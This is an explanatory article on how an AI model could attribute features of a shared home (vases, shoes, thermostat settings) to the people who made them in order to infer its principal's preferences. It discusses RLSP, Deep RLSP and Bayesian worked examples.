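# Whose preferences does the world show? Attributing features of a shared world to the people and processes that made them

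## What does it mean to ask who made a feature of the world?

An AI system that acts on a person's behalf has to find out what that person wants. It can learn from instructions, from ratings, or from watching the person do things. In recent years, researchers have also used the state in which people leave their surroundings. A swept floor, for example, suggests that someone in the house likes floors swept. The inference is easy where one occupant controls everything. But most places are shaped by several occupants, perhaps an absent owner, council or government rules, and a fair amount of accident, so the AI also has to judge which agent or process produced what it observes. This judgement, usually a probability, is called an attribution.

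Suppose Alice rents a flat with Ben and buys a household robot. The robot works for Alice, so she is its principal, the person whose wishes it should serve. Ben, the landlord, the previous tenants and the authority that writes the fire regulations are all third parties, meaning people or organisations, other than the principal and the AI, that have shaped the flat or could shape it. On its first morning, the robot has no record of the past, only the world state, which is how things are at the moment it looks.

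A feature is one describable aspect of the world state. In one home, for example, a vase stands unbroken in the hall. Shoes are lined up by the front door, which could be Alice's habit or Ben's. The thermostat is at 20°C. A regulation requires the kitchen's fire door to stay shut. The walls are beige because the landlord chose beige. Dust lies along the skirting boards, and nobody put it there.

### Why a room is evidence of what people want

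The argument for inferring people's preferences from a room is that keeping it the way they want takes effort. Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019), in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, imagine a robot whose owner asks it to go to a door but forgets to add that it should not break the vase on the way. People forget to state such wishes because they are already met. The robot can still infer the wish, because the owner has been walking around the room for some time and the vase is intact, though many careless routes would have broken it. Shah and colleagues conclude that the owner was following one of the relatively few policies that leave vases intact, and so must have cared about them.

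The strength of that "must" depends on how easily things could have gone otherwise. If the owner cared nothing for vases, one on a narrow stand in a busy hall would probably get broken, while one on top of a wardrobe would survive.

Shah and Krasheninnikov (2019), in *Learning preferences by looking at the world*, put the general idea in terms of reward functions, which model preferences by scoring states of the world by how much an agent wants them. If something takes effort to bring about or maintain, it will not happen under most reward functions, so seeing it narrows down which one the person has. In their example, a basket of apples sits beside an apple tree. The apples did not get into the basket by themselves, so someone presumably wanted them picked. Dust, however, would gather on a vase under almost any reward function, so a robot that sees a dusty vase has no reason to infer that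 the person likes or dislikes dust.

In the version that Shah and colleagues use, the reward is a weighted sum of features:

r(s) = θ₁f₁(s) + θ₂f₂(s) + …

Here s is a state, each f is a number that describes one feature of it, such as how many vases are broken, and each θ is the weight the person puts on that feature. A negative weight on broken vases means the person wants vases whole, and a weight of zero means they don't care. Learning what someone wants then means estimating the weights. Researchers call this inverse reinforcement learning when the estimates are based on the person's behaviour or its results. Shah and colleagues built an algorithm that attempts to estimate the weights from a single state.

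The robot also needs a model of dynamics, meaning how the world changes with and without anyone acting on it. The model must reflect that broken vases do not mend themselves and that dust settles unaided. Shah and colleagues note that without such a model, it is hard to tell whether humans created a feature.

Infants, like engineers, infer value from effort. In *Ten-month-old infants infer the value of goals from the costs of actions*, Liu, Ullman and colleagues (2017) showed 80 infants short films of a character approaching, or declining to approach, two others. In one experiment, the character jumped a low barrier to reach one companion but refused a medium one. For the other companion, it jumped the medium barrier and refused only a high one. The character then chose between the two companions on level ground, where both were equally easy to reach. The infants looked longer, the usual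 sign of surprise in such studies, when it chose the companion for whom it had made less effort. Two more experiments, one with ramps and one with gaps to jump, found the same result. Across all three, the infants looked for an average of about 27 seconds at the surprising choice and 21.6 seconds at the expected one.

Liu and colleagues describe the reasoning with the equation U = R − C, where an agent chooses the action with the highest utility (U), which is its reward (R) minus its cost (C). An observer who sees the agent accept a high cost can infer that the reward is high. Both the cost and the reward belong to a single agent. *Toddlers Prefer Agents Who Help Those Facing Harder Tasks* describes the literature as focused mostly on such cases, in which an agent's actions have consequences only for itself.

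Alice's flat breaks the restriction because two people walk past the vase, and the one who took care of it may not be Alice. A feature of the flat is evidence about Alice's preferences only to the extent that she made it, kept it or chose it. Making a feature is the most straightforward case. Keeping one is weaker evidence. If Ben set the thermostat to 20°C and Alice has left it there all winter, she may approve of the temperature or merely put up with it, and the two can look identical. Choosing is often weaker still. Alice saw the beige walls before she signed the lease, so she presumably does not find beige unbearable, but she was also choosing a rent, a street and a number of bedrooms.

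A feature that Alice made entirely herself may still reveal little about her particular taste. *Explaining Why Things Go Where They Go* (Fashae, Burke and colleagues, 2025) breaks down people's preferences about where objects belong into four parts: whether the item fits the space, whether people can easily reach the things they use often, whether items for the same task sit together, and whether the item is where people would usually expect to find it. Shoes by a front door do well on nearly all of these in nearly any home. If Alice put them there, the robot learns only that she shares a common preference, which it could have assumed without seeing the shoes.

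### Cause, preference and say

"Who made this?" usually contains three questions: which person or process caused the feature, whose preference it expresses, and who has a say over it now and may decide whether it stays. In a flat with a single owner-occupier, the answer to all three is often the same person, which is why they are easy to confuse.

Ben hangs a picture in the hall because Alice asked him to, so the picture reflects Alice's preference even though Ben put it there. A robot that correctly worked out that Ben had drilled the hole, but then attributed the picture to Ben's tastes, would lose one of the better clues to Alice's. The robot needs to distinguish the person who decided on a feature from the person who physically produced it, and small children already have this distinction. According to Jara-Ettinger and Schachner (2024), who review research on how people infer the history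 of objects, children understand from preschool age that creating an artefact involves both designing it and physically making it.

Next, Alice buys an armchair that Ben wanted. She paid for it, owns it and could sell it, so she has the say over it, but the preference for that chair is Ben's. The purchase does reveal something about Alice, though hardly that she likes the chair. She may be fond of Ben, or she may have wanted to end an argument. Liu and colleagues open their paper with a similar case. A person reaching for an apple may be hungry, may be fetching it for someone else, or may have preferred a banana but not enough to go out and buy one.

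Cause and say come apart over a shelf. A former tenant put it up and left it to Alice on moving out. Its height and its position over the radiator were the tenant's idea. None of that gives the tenant any standing now, and Alice can take the shelf down without consulting the person who built it. (The landlord may have views about the holes.)

Research on household robots already distinguishes, to some extent, between what people prefer and who has a say. *EgoAsk* (2026), a paper on teaching such robots about people's belongings, describes some methods that infer ownership from who carries which objects, and others that infer placement preferences from how a household arranges its things. Placement preferences guide the robot when it tidies or lays a table, while ownership limits what it may do with somebody's belongings. Robots have begun to learn about ownership, but ownership is only part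 of having a say, since a tenant can have the use of a wall without the right to paint it.

Some signs of who has a say are visible in the state of the world. For example, Jara-Ettinger and Schachner describe a small object that someone leaves on a seat to show that it is taken. The object works without blocking anyone, because other people infer that somebody put it there on purpose.

Here is how the features from the robot's first morning come out, with some guesswork where the flat alone does not settle the matter.

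| Feature | Cause | Whose preference | Who has a say now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unbroken vase | Everyone who has walked round it | Alice's, Ben's or both | The vase's owner |
| Shoes in a row | Alice or Ben | Probably that of whoever lined them up | Each owner, over their own pair |
| Thermostat at 20°C | Whoever last turned it | Alice's, Ben's or a compromise | Alice and Ben |
| Shut fire door | Whoever closed it, under a regulation | The regulator's | Nobody in the flat |
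| Beige walls | The landlord | The landlord's, if only for cheap paint | The landlord, under the lease |
| Dust | Settling particles | Nobody's | Alice and Ben |

A robot that looked only for Alice's preferences would find none in the shut fire door, and might prop it open to make its own work easier. No one made the dust, and it doesn't reflect anyone's wishes, but Alice and Ben can still decide whether it stays.

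### Weighing two suspects

The robot will seldom be certain of any of this, so it needs a way to weigh competing explanations. The standard tool is Bayes' rule. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* (2003) recommends it for inferring causes from their effects, because the probability of an effect given a cause is often fairly easy to judge. In the flat, the robot can estimate fairly well how often Ben would leave shoes in a row, but it would have much less to go on if it had to judge directly how probable it is that a row of shoes is Ben's work.

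The most convenient version of the rule uses odds. The odds of one hypothesis against another are the number of times more probable the first is than the second. The likelihood ratio is the number of times more probable an observation is under the first hypothesis than under the second, and it measures the strength of the evidence. The rule is then a single multiplication:

odds after the observation = odds before it × likelihood ratio

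Take the shoes, with invented figures. Alice works from home and passes through the hall about twice as often as Ben, so before it considers how the shoes are arranged the robot puts the odds that Alice rather than Ben arranged them at 2:1. It has also looked into both bedrooms. Alice's other shoes lie in a heap and Ben's stand in pairs along the wall. From this it estimates that Alice, if she had dealt with the shoes in the hall, would have left them in a neat row one time in ten, and Ben eight times in ten. The likelihood ratio for Alice against Ben is 0.1 to 0.8, or 1:8. So the new odds are

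2:1 × 1:8 = 2:8 = 1:4

and Ben, who began as the less likely of the two, is now four times as likely as Alice. If nobody else could have done it, the probability that it was Alice is one in five. If a visiting friend is also a possibility, that last figure falls, but the odds between Alice and Ben remain 1:4. Arbital's *Bayes' rule* makes the same point with the suspects in a murder: the comparison between any of them holds however much probability is left over for the rest.

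The calculation is only about cause. To learn what Alice prefers, the robot has to apply the same rule to a different pair of hypotheses, for instance that Alice wants the shoes in a row and that she does not care. Suppose Ben lines them up every evening whatever she thinks. A row of shoes is then equally probable under both hypotheses, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the odds do not change. The picture in the hall is evidence of Alice's preference, even though she never touched the drill. Ben is very unlikely to have hung it if she had not wanted it, so the likelihood ratio in favour of her liking it is well above 1.

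This makes the earlier claim about making, keeping and choosing more exact. A feature is evidence about Alice's preferences to the extent that different preferences would have changed the chance of finding it. Cause matters to the robot mainly because causing a feature is the usual way her preferences could have changed that chance. When Alice and Ben might each have produced the feature, the calculation is more complicated, because good evidence that one of them did can make it less likely that the other did (statisticians call this explaining away).

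Bayes' rule compares only the hypotheses that someone has thought to include, which matters in a shared flat. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic*, evidence supports a hypothesis by undermining its competitors. A hypothesis that nobody included cannot gain support, however well it would have explained the shoes. The early methods for reading preferences from a state consider only what a single human did. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020), which treats many kinds of human feedback as choices from a set of options, interprets an observed state through the histories of one human's actions that could have led to it. Shah and colleagues mention environments created by several humans with different goals only as something to model in future work. Rohin Shah acknowledged in 2019 that their method assumes exactly one human acting in the environment, when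 in reality there are billions with different preferences. A robot that relied on this method in Alice's flat could attribute Ben's row of shoes only to Alice.

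## How can an AI read one person's preferences from the state of a room?

Suppose Alice lives alone. The simplest way for a robot to infer what she wants from the state of her room would be to simulate how she would have acted under every possible reward function, then keep the functions that produce a room like hers. Shah and Krasheninnikov call this procedure completely intractable because there are far too many reward functions to try. Reward Learning by Simulating the Past (RLSP), an algorithm that Shah and colleagues published in 2019, gets a similar result with a manageable amount of computation, at least in very small worlds. No household robot runs on RLSP, but it is still the clearest account of how a single state can carry information about a person.

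### Adding up the pasts

Alice begins in some earlier state, s₋T, takes T actions, and leaves the room in the state s₀. The robot arrives at that moment and sees only s₀. Many different pasts, meaning sequences of states and actions, could have ended there. If Alice's reward weights are θ, the probability of any one past is

p(past | θ) = p(s₋T) × the product, over all T steps, of π(a | s, θ) × D(s′ | s, a)

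Here π is the probability that Alice takes action a in state s, and D is the dynamics, the probability that the world then moves to state s′. The robot does not know which past happened, so it adds up all the pasts that end in the state it sees:

p(s₀ | θ) = the sum of p(past | θ) over every past that ends in s₀

RLSP picks the θ that makes this sum largest. In their experiments, Shah and colleagues also included a prior that favours weights near zero.

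The formula needs a model of how Alice acts. If she always took the best action, one careless moment would rule out the correct hypothesis. RLSP therefore treats her as noisily rational:

π(a | s, θ) = exp(Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(Q(s, a′))

Q(s, a) measures how well she can expect to do if she takes action a now and carries on in the same noisy way. The sum in the denominator runs over all her available actions. She picks almost at random between two actions that are about equally good, but if one is much better, she nearly always takes it.

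An example with invented figures shows how strong the evidence can be. Each time Alice crosses the hall, she can walk round the vase, which takes one unit of effort, or walk straight through it, which takes no effort but breaks it. One hypothesis is that she doesn't care about the vase, and the other is that she dislikes breaking it as much as she dislikes four units of effort. If each crossing is a separate decision, an indifferent Alice walks round with probability 1/(1 + e), or about 0.27, and an Alice who cares does so with probability 1/(1 + e⁻³), or about 0.95. After one crossing, an intact vase favours the caring hypothesis by about 3.5 to 1. After ten crossings, the vase has about a 62% chance of being intact if she cares and about two chances in a million if she doesn't, so the likelihood ratio is over 300,000 to 1.

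RLSP finds the best weights by gradient ascent. It starts from a guess, computes which small change in the weights would raise the (logarithm of the) probability of s₀ fastest, makes that change and repeats. The direction of change is

∇ ln p(s₀ | θ) = Σ p(past | s₀, θ) × ∇ ln p(past | θ)

The last term is what ordinary inverse reinforcement learning would compute if the robot had watched Alice live through that past. It roughly compares the features in that past with the features that the current guess about Alice would predict. The robot computes this term for every past and averages the results, counting each past in proportion to its probability given s₀ and the current guess. If the imagined pasts contain fewer broken vases than the guess predicts, the weight on broken vases goes down. Shah and colleagues could compute this average exactly only because their worlds were small enough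 to list every state.

### Five small worlds

They tested RLSP in gridworlds, which are simulated rooms made of squares. In most of them, the robot's instructions mentioned only a purple door that it should reach and left out something else that Alice wanted. The robot then combined the two sources of information:

θ_final = θ_Alice + λθ_spec

θ_spec stands for the instructions, θ_Alice for the weights that RLSP inferred, and λ for the balance between them. The instructions have to be in there because a robot that followed only the inferred weights would mostly stand still. RLSP looks for weights that explain why Alice left the room as it is, so the room as it is tends to score well.

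Shah and colleagues compared RLSP with three alternatives. One robot followed only its instructions. Another received a penalty for any change to the features of the room. A third used relative reachability, which penalizes making states harder to reach than they would have been if the robot had done nothing. The table gives the results when RLSP knew Alice's starting state.

| World | Instructions alone | Penalty for any change | Relative reachability | RLSP |
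|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vase in the way | Breaks the vase | Avoids it | Avoids it | Avoids it |
| Toy train | Fails | Breaks the train | Avoids damage | Avoids damage |
| Apples | Acts arbitrarily | Does nothing | Picks no apples | Picks apples |
| Batteries, with the train left out of the instructions | Lets the train stop | Lets the train stop | Lets the train stop | Replaces the battery |
| Far-away vase | Breaks the vase | Avoids it | Avoids it | Breaks the vase |

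In the apple world, the robot had no instructions. Alice had started with an empty basket, and the robot found two apples in it. RLSP inferred that she wanted apples in baskets, so the robot picked more. RLSP also put a small positive weight on carrying apples, which was spurious but did no harm.

The battery world had a train that would stop after ten time steps without a new battery. Alice had started with two batteries, and one was left. From this, RLSP inferred that she wanted the train to run and also that she disliked batteries. The two preferences are nearly impossible to tell apart when the only evidence is a missing battery and a moving train. The robot still replaced the battery. Both penalties counted using up a battery as damage, so they worked here only when the instructions mentioned the train and the penalty was small.

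For attribution, the toy train is the most informative of the five. It runs round a fixed track and breaks if anyone steps on it. The robot penalized for any change broke the train immediately, because a broken train stops moving. RLSP put a negative weight on broken trains but no weight on the train's position, even though the position kept changing. This is because whether the train is intact depends on where Alice walked, but a running train moves along the track whatever she wants. The chance of finding a running train at a particular point is therefore the same under every hypothesis about her, so a weight on its position cannot make s₀ more probable.

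The far-away vase stands well off any sensible route from Alice's starting point to her goal, but directly on the robot's route. RLSP gave broken vases a weight near zero, and the robot walked through the vase. We can see why by changing one figure in the hall example. Suppose the route through the vase now takes five units more effort than the other one. An indifferent Alice would avoid the vase more than 99% of the time because it is out of her way, so ten crossings without breakage favour the caring hypothesis by only about 1.07 to 1.

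Shah and colleagues present this as a limitation of their algorithm. In *Learning What to Do by Simulating the Past*, Lindner, Shah and colleagues (2021) reused the same world and argued instead that an algorithm *should not* learn much from the intact vase, because it is so little evidence. They are right about the inference, but the robot is wrong to then treat a weight of zero as permission, because it has found only that Alice never had a reason to go near the vase. The two penalties kept the robot away from the vase because they don't depend on evidence about Alice.

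### Known dynamics do the attributing

RLSP separates the effects of Alice's actions from changes that would happen without her only through D, the dynamics. If broken vases in the hall mended themselves overnight, the robot would expect an intact vase in the morning whether or not Alice cared about it, even with her effort, preferences and noisy way of choosing unchanged. The likelihood ratio would fall to 1 from over 300,000, so the intact vase would no longer be evidence about her preferences.

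A robot with no model of how the world changes could still look for patterns in what it sees. It might notice many intact vases and no broken ones, and decide to keep vases intact. Rohin Shah has pointed out that the same robot might also stop anyone from putting up warning signs near cliffs, because most cliffs have none. From the pattern alone, the robot can't learn that vases stay whole because people take care of them, while cliffs lack signs because nobody has got round to putting them up.

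Lindner and colleagues ran something close to this experiment. They stripped out the simulated past and simply rewarded the robot for keeping the features of the state it had observed. In the toy train world, the robot broke things. In the battery world, it concluded that batteries should not be used up, which was the opposite of what Alice had shown by using one. In the apple world it did pick apples, but it also valued staying where it had started, so it neglected the furthest tree. (It broke the ordinary vase too, though they blame this on how the features were encoded.)

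Obtaining the dynamics is a harder problem. Shah and colleagues supplied them by hand, together with the features, and a robot cannot learn how the world works from one snapshot of it. In 2019 Shah was not very worried about this, because dynamics are facts about the world that do not depend on anyone's values, and he expected powerful AI systems to understand them well. That seems reasonable for vases and trains, but less so for a shared flat, where the dynamics would have to include Ben's behavior, which does depend on his values.

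*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* offers another way to read a state, in which the dynamics do less. It treats the state as if Alice had picked it from a set of possible states:

P(s | r) = exp(β × R(s)) / Σ exp(β × R(s′))

R(s) is the average reward, according to the reward function r, of all the pasts that end in s, and β is how rational the person is. For example, a robot might be able to reach its goal either by a paved path or across a carpet. If the carpet is pristine, the robot infers that people have chosen to keep off it. RLSP would draw much the same conclusion, but it adds up the probabilities of the pasts, whereas this formula averages their rewards and then compares the result with the averages for other states. The average gives equal weight to every past that ends in s, so a past that involves a freak accident has as much influence as an ordinary one.

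The inference then depends on which states belong in the set. The paper acknowledges that the robot may get the set wrong, because nobody observes an implicit set of options. For example, if the robot includes flats with green and white walls among Alice's options, it will treat her beige walls as her choice, even if the lease forbids her to paint.

### How long, and starting from what?

The designers of RLSP also have to tell it how long Alice has been acting, T. Shah and colleagues found that the robot did worse when the assumed T was too short, because one or two actions could have served almost any goal. When the assumed T was too long, RLSP still learned what the robot should avoid, but it got worse at finding tasks to perform. For example, two apples in a basket after a hundred time steps suggest that Alice hardly cares about apples, since she could have picked many more. In the battery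 world, assuming a T of 100 implied that Alice had waited until the 98th step to replace the battery, which fits no reward function well.

In a flat, T is roughly the length of the tenancy. If Alice moved in on Friday but the robot assumes she has lived there for five years, it will credit her with five years of care over the vase. This error can be large. In the invented hall, going from one crossing to ten raised the evidence from 3.5:1 to more than 300,000:1.

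RLSP also assumes that Alice's plan ends when the robot arrives. Shah gives the example of a robot that arrives the day before Alice moves house, finds the living room full of boxes, and infers that she likes having boxes there.

The starting state, s₋T, already includes whatever the landlord and previous tenants did before Alice arrived, and the model accounts for them nowhere else. If the robot knows that the walls were beige when she moved in, it has no reason to suppose that she painted them. Otherwise, it has to consider a range of starting states, including some in which other people had already painted the walls.

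Shah and colleagues tested this by making every starting state equally likely. The inferred preferences mostly became weaker. For example, the weight on apples in baskets fell because one or both apples might have been there before Alice began. With a known starting state, RLSP had wrongly inferred that Alice liked walking on carpet, because the few routes that fitted the evidence happened to cross carpet. The weight on carpet dropped to nearly zero when many starting states were possible.

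The far-away vase also survived. As far as the robot knew, Alice might have started at the purple door, and her shortest route from there would have gone through the vase, so its being intact again counted as evidence. Shah and colleagues remark that uncertainty can, counterintuitively, improve the results. Here it improved the robot's behaviour but led it to a mistaken attribution, because Alice had started in the far corner and never had to take care to avoid the vase. Overall, they found RLSP fairly robust to the choice of starting state, though they warn that this may be specific to gridworlds.

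### What came of it

Two years later, Lindner and colleagues extended the method to worlds with too many states to list. Their version, Deep RLSP, samples possible pasts instead of summing over all of them. Starting from s₀, one neural network predicts which action came just before, another predicts the state before that action, and the process repeats. The algorithm then simulates forwards from that starting point, using its current estimate of the reward, and adjusts the weights until the forward and backward simulations contain the same features. Another network learns the features, so nobody has to write them by hand.

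However, it learned only the backward model of the dynamics and used a physics simulator as the forward model. When Lindner and colleagues replaced the simulator with a learned model, the resulting behaviour worked inside the model but failed in the actual environment.

They tested Deep RLSP on simulated bodies. It learned to make a "cheetah" run forwards, scoring an average of 4,591 from a single snapshot of running and 6,917 from ten. A system trained directly on the true reward scored 13,236. The shortcut that ignores the past did surprisingly well, scoring 6,466 from one snapshot of forward running and beating Deep RLSP by 12,443 to 5,730 on backward running. Lindner and colleagues conclude that a single state specifies running very well. One likely reason is that their snapshots included the speed of every joint, so they recorded the movement itself. The state of a room rarely records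 behavior so directly. Simulating the past did help with a harder skill, balancing on the front leg, which Deep RLSP learned fairly well from one snapshot and the shortcut did not learn at all.

The scores for Deep RLSP and the shortcut are averages over three runs, and some varied widely between runs. On a pendulum-balancing task, Deep RLSP averaged 303 out of 1,000 with a standard error of 299. It also looked back at most ten time steps, because errors in the backward model built up and longer pasts gave worse results. Ten steps would cover very little of a tenancy. Like the original, Deep RLSP assumes that one person produced the state.

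Shah later wrote his doctoral dissertation on preference information in the state of the world, according to the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Rohin Shah Publishes Dissertation*. Direct successors to the algorithm are hard to find, but other fields have taken up parts of the idea.

In cognitive science, *Inferring the Future by Imagining the Past* (Chandra, Chen and colleagues, 2023) models how people guess someone's goal from a still picture. Earlier work simulated journeys forwards from possible starting points and discarded those that missed the observed position, which took over 300,000 simulations per goal in a grid of 49 squares. Chandra and colleagues work backwards from the observed position, much as computer graphics programs trace light from the camera back to the lamp. Ten samples per goal were enough for inferences of comparable quality, and the model's predictions matched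 people's judgements in three behavioural studies. The model also avoids the problem with the moving boxes, because it allows the snapshot to come from any point on the journey. But it still covers only one agent, who has one goal and appears in the picture.

Most household robotics research has not relied on simulating the past. In *Personalized Robotic Object Rearrangement from Scene Context*, Ramachandruni and Chernova (2025) use a language model to summarise how someone has arranged objects before, and then to place new objects among those already on the shelves. To test such systems, they asked 72 people to each arrange six sets of objects in one simulated pantry, fridge, cabinet, dresser or display shelf. They then removed some of the objects and had each system predict where that person would put them. Systems that used both the earlier arrangements and the current shelves did better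 than systems that used only one, and the new method came closest to reproducing people's own arrangements.

The design makes attribution unnecessary because the person whose preferences the system is learning placed every object on the shelves, and no one in the dataset shares a fridge.

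## What changes when several people made the state?

Alice shares her fridge with Ben, and RLSP has no place for him, because it infers only one person's reward weights. The obvious extension gives each person their own weights and their own way of acting, and lets the world respond to both of them:

p(past | θ_A, θ_B) = p(s₋T) × the product, over all T steps, of π_A(a_A | s, θ_A) × π_B(a_B | s, θ_B) × D(s′ | s, a_A, a_B)

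Here θ_A and θ_B are Alice's and Ben's weights, and a_A and a_B are what they do at each step. The other symbols mean what they did when Alice lived alone. Adding up the pasts that end in the observed state gives p(s₀ | θ_A, θ_B). The robot works for Alice, so it then averages over what Ben might want:

p(s₀ | θ_A) = the sum, over every possible θ_B, of p(θ_B | θ_A) × p(s₀ | θ_A, θ_B)

The term p(θ_B | θ_A) is there because Alice's wishes may be a clue to Ben's. Flatmates sometimes choose each other for their habits, and nearly everyone dislikes broken plates.

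The model also has to include who could affect each feature, because a feature is no evidence about the preferences of someone who had no chance to affect it. The landlord chose the paint but has not been in the hall since, so someone else must have lined up the shoes. In Shah and colleagues' far-away vase world, the intact vase was no evidence about Alice because her route never went near it. If Ben's bedroom were beyond it, the vase would be strong evidence about Ben but still none about Alice. Finding out who had access is often easy (Ben may have been abroad all week), and it can settle an attribution before the robot has to reason about anybody's preferences.

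### The shoes again

Take the row of shoes once more, with simpler invented figures and without the evidence from the bedrooms. The robot starts with a probability of 0.5 that Alice values order. If she does, she lines up the shoes with probability 0.8, and if she doesn't, with probability 0.2. Suppose for the moment that she lives alone and the robot finds the shoes in a row. The probability that she values order becomes

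0.5 × 0.8 / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8

Now Ben moves in. He lines up the shoes with probability 0.6, whatever Alice wants and whatever she does. The shoes end up in a row unless both of them leave the job undone. If Alice values order, both leave it undone with probability 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08, so the chance of a row is 0.92. If she doesn't, the figures are 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32 and 0.68. The robot's new estimate is

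0.5 × 0.92 / (0.5 × 0.92 + 0.5 × 0.68) = 0.92 / 1.60 = 0.575

So the same row of shoes, which was fairly good evidence with a likelihood ratio of 4, is now very weak evidence with a ratio of about 1.35. The table shows some variations.

| What the robot finds | Chance of this if Alice values order | Chance of this if she doesn't | Probability that she values order |
|---|---|---|---|
| A row, and Alice lives alone | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
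| A row, and Ben may have made it | 0.92 | 0.68 | 0.575 |
| A row, and Ben was away | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| A row, and the robot saw Ben make it | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Scattered shoes, and Alice lives alone | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Scattered shoes, and Ben lives there too | 0.08 | 0.32 | 0.2 |

(The two chances in the fourth line are the chances of seeing a row given that Ben has made one.) Scattered shoes tell us as much about whether Alice values order when Ben is in the flat as when he isn't. For the shoes to stay scattered, Ben must have left them alone, which has probability 0.4 whether or not Alice values order. The chance of scattered shoes is therefore multiplied by 0.4 in both cases, and the 0.4 cancels in their ratio.

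The fall from 0.575 to 0.5 when the robot sees Ben at work is a case of explaining away. If the robot sees only the row, the probability that Alice lined up the shoes is 0.5/0.8, or 0.625, and the probability that Ben did is 0.75. These add up to more than one because both may have helped. Once the robot knows that Ben did it, Alice is no longer needed to explain the row, and the probability that she did it too drops back to 0.5. The estimate of her preference falls with it. People reason this way as well, though they usually adjust less than the probabilities imply.

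The 0.5 is right only if Ben got to the shoes before Alice had a chance to straighten them. If she had already walked past and left them in a heap, the evidence is the same as if the robot had seen scattered shoes, and the right figure is 0.2. A robot that arrives afterwards and finds a neat row cannot tell which of these happened.

A tidy flatmate also makes it less likely that the robot will learn much on a given morning. The robot finds scattered shoes half the time when Alice lives alone, 20% of the time when Ben lives with her, and about 3% of the time when she has three flatmates like Ben. With three such flatmates, scattered shoes would still lower the estimate to 0.2, but on nearly every morning the robot would see a row, which would raise the estimate only to 0.51.

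### When one person is enough, and when it takes two

The contrast between a row and a heap assumes that either person's action is enough to produce the row and that the two people act independently. In *Explaining 'explaining away'*, Wellman and Henrion (1993) point out that confirming one cause can also raise belief in another, and analyse how this depends on how the causes interact.

Some features come about only when everyone helps. Alice and Ben have a sofa that neither can lift alone, and the robot finds it by the window. *Reasoning with Conjunctive Causes* (Rehder, 2011) uses the term "conjunctive" for causes that must all be present, and shows that they imply sharply different patterns of reasoning from causes that can each produce the effect alone. With the same figures as in the shoe example, Alice is willing to lift with probability 0.8 if she wants the sofa by the window and 0.2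 if she doesn't, and Ben is willing with probability 0.6 either way. The sofa therefore moves with probability 0.48 if Alice wants it there and 0.12 if she doesn't. Ben's 0.6 cancels, so the moved sofa raises the estimate that Alice wanted it there from 0.5 to 0.8, as if she lived alone. The *unmoved* sofa is now ambiguous. It lowers the estimate only to 0.37, because Ben may have been the one who refused. If the robot learns that Ben has a bad back and couldn't have lifted the sofa, the unmoved sofa is no evidence about Alice at all.

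The vase belongs with the sofa because it stays whole in a busy hall only if everybody who passes takes care, so an intact vase is evidence about each of them. Ben's crossings lower the vase's chance of surviving by the same factor whether or not Alice cares about it, so they don't change the likelihood ratio from her crossings. This holds only while Ben can't protect the vase from Alice. If he moved it into an alcove on his first day, or has replaced it twice, his care alone is enough to explain the intact vase, and hers is in doubt again. If the vase is broken, either of them could have broken it.

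Other features have exactly one maker, and the robot doesn't know which. A thermostat shows the choice of whoever turned it last. Suppose Alice and Ben are equally likely to have done so. If it was Alice, a high setting has probability 0.8 if she likes a warm flat and 0.2 if she doesn't. If it was Ben, it has probability 0.5 either way. The chances of a high setting are then

0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.65 and 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.35

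so a high setting raises the estimate that Alice likes warmth from 0.5 to 0.65, and a low one lowers it to 0.35. If she lived alone, the figures would be 0.8 and 0.2. Here the doubt about who did it weakens the evidence equally in both directions, and no setting gives the robot an undiluted reading of Alice. If the two of them settled on a temperature together, the robot faces a different difficulty, since some joint outcomes cannot be split between their makers at all.

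The assumption of independence is the more fragile of the two. Suppose Ben is considerate, and lines up the shoes with probability 0.9 if Alice values order and 0.3 if she doesn't. A row then raises the probability that Alice values order to 0.69, and scattered shoes lower it to 0.03. Seeing Ben make the row before Alice had her chance raises it further, to 0.75, whereas under independence this was no evidence about her. The picture in the hall is the same kind of case, since Ben hung it because Alice asked.

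Ben might instead tend to step in where Alice won't. He lines up the shoes with probability 0.3 if she values order, because he expects her to do it, and 0.9 if she doesn't. A row now lowers the estimate slightly, to 0.48, and scattered shoes raise it to 0.64, so each observation moves the estimate in the opposite direction from before. In both versions Ben lines up the shoes 60% of the time overall, so the robot could not tell the versions apart by counting how often he does it.

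### Preferences that everybody shares

At the opposite extreme from independence, Alice and Ben have the same preferences. Suppose the robot knows that either both of them value order or neither does, and that each lines up the shoes with probability 0.8 if they value order and 0.2 if they don't. Whether it sees Alice or Ben make the row, its estimate that Alice values order is 0.8. The robot may still need to know who made the row for other reasons, but attributing it to the wrong person would not change its estimate of Alice's preferences.

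Shah and colleagues proposed using this kind of agreement to separate Alice's standing wishes from her old errands. The weights that RLSP infers mix the two, which is partly why they often conflict with the robot's instructions. The proposal would split the weights into two parts. θ_task would cover whatever Alice happened to be doing, such as going to the black door, and θ_frame would cover what should stay true whatever anyone is doing, such as vases remaining whole. The robot would then combine its instructions with θ_frame alone.

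This requires a way to separate the two parts, and one of their ideas was to treat the environment as the work of several humans with different goals. They would all share the frame but have different tasks, so comparing them would distinguish the frame from the tasks. On this view Ben helps, because he and Alice have different errands but both dislike broken vases.

Two papers from 2023 tested similar ideas, using records of behaviour instead of a single state. *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations* (Kim, Swamy and colleagues, 2023) starts from the observation that a friend you asked to make toast would not break your plates, whether making the toast or washing up. The algorithm is given the reward for each task. It looks for behaviour that would have earned more reward but that the demonstrator avoided, and infers that a constraint forbids it.

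An algorithm that sees only one task can infer constraints that don't exist. In one experiment, a simulated four-legged robot had to cross a maze and was penalized for walking through walls. From demonstrations of a single route, the algorithm inferred enough nonexistent walls to block more than half of the experiment's ten routes. It couldn't distinguish places the robot was forbidden to go from places it had no need to go. Learning a separate set of walls from each route and then combining them, by averaging or by taking the maximum, also failed. When the algorithm trained a single network on all ten routes together, it recovered roughly the right maze. By analogy, a household robot should assume from the start that Alice and Ben share one set of limits and find the set that fits everyone, rather than infer each person's limits separately and then look for the overlap.

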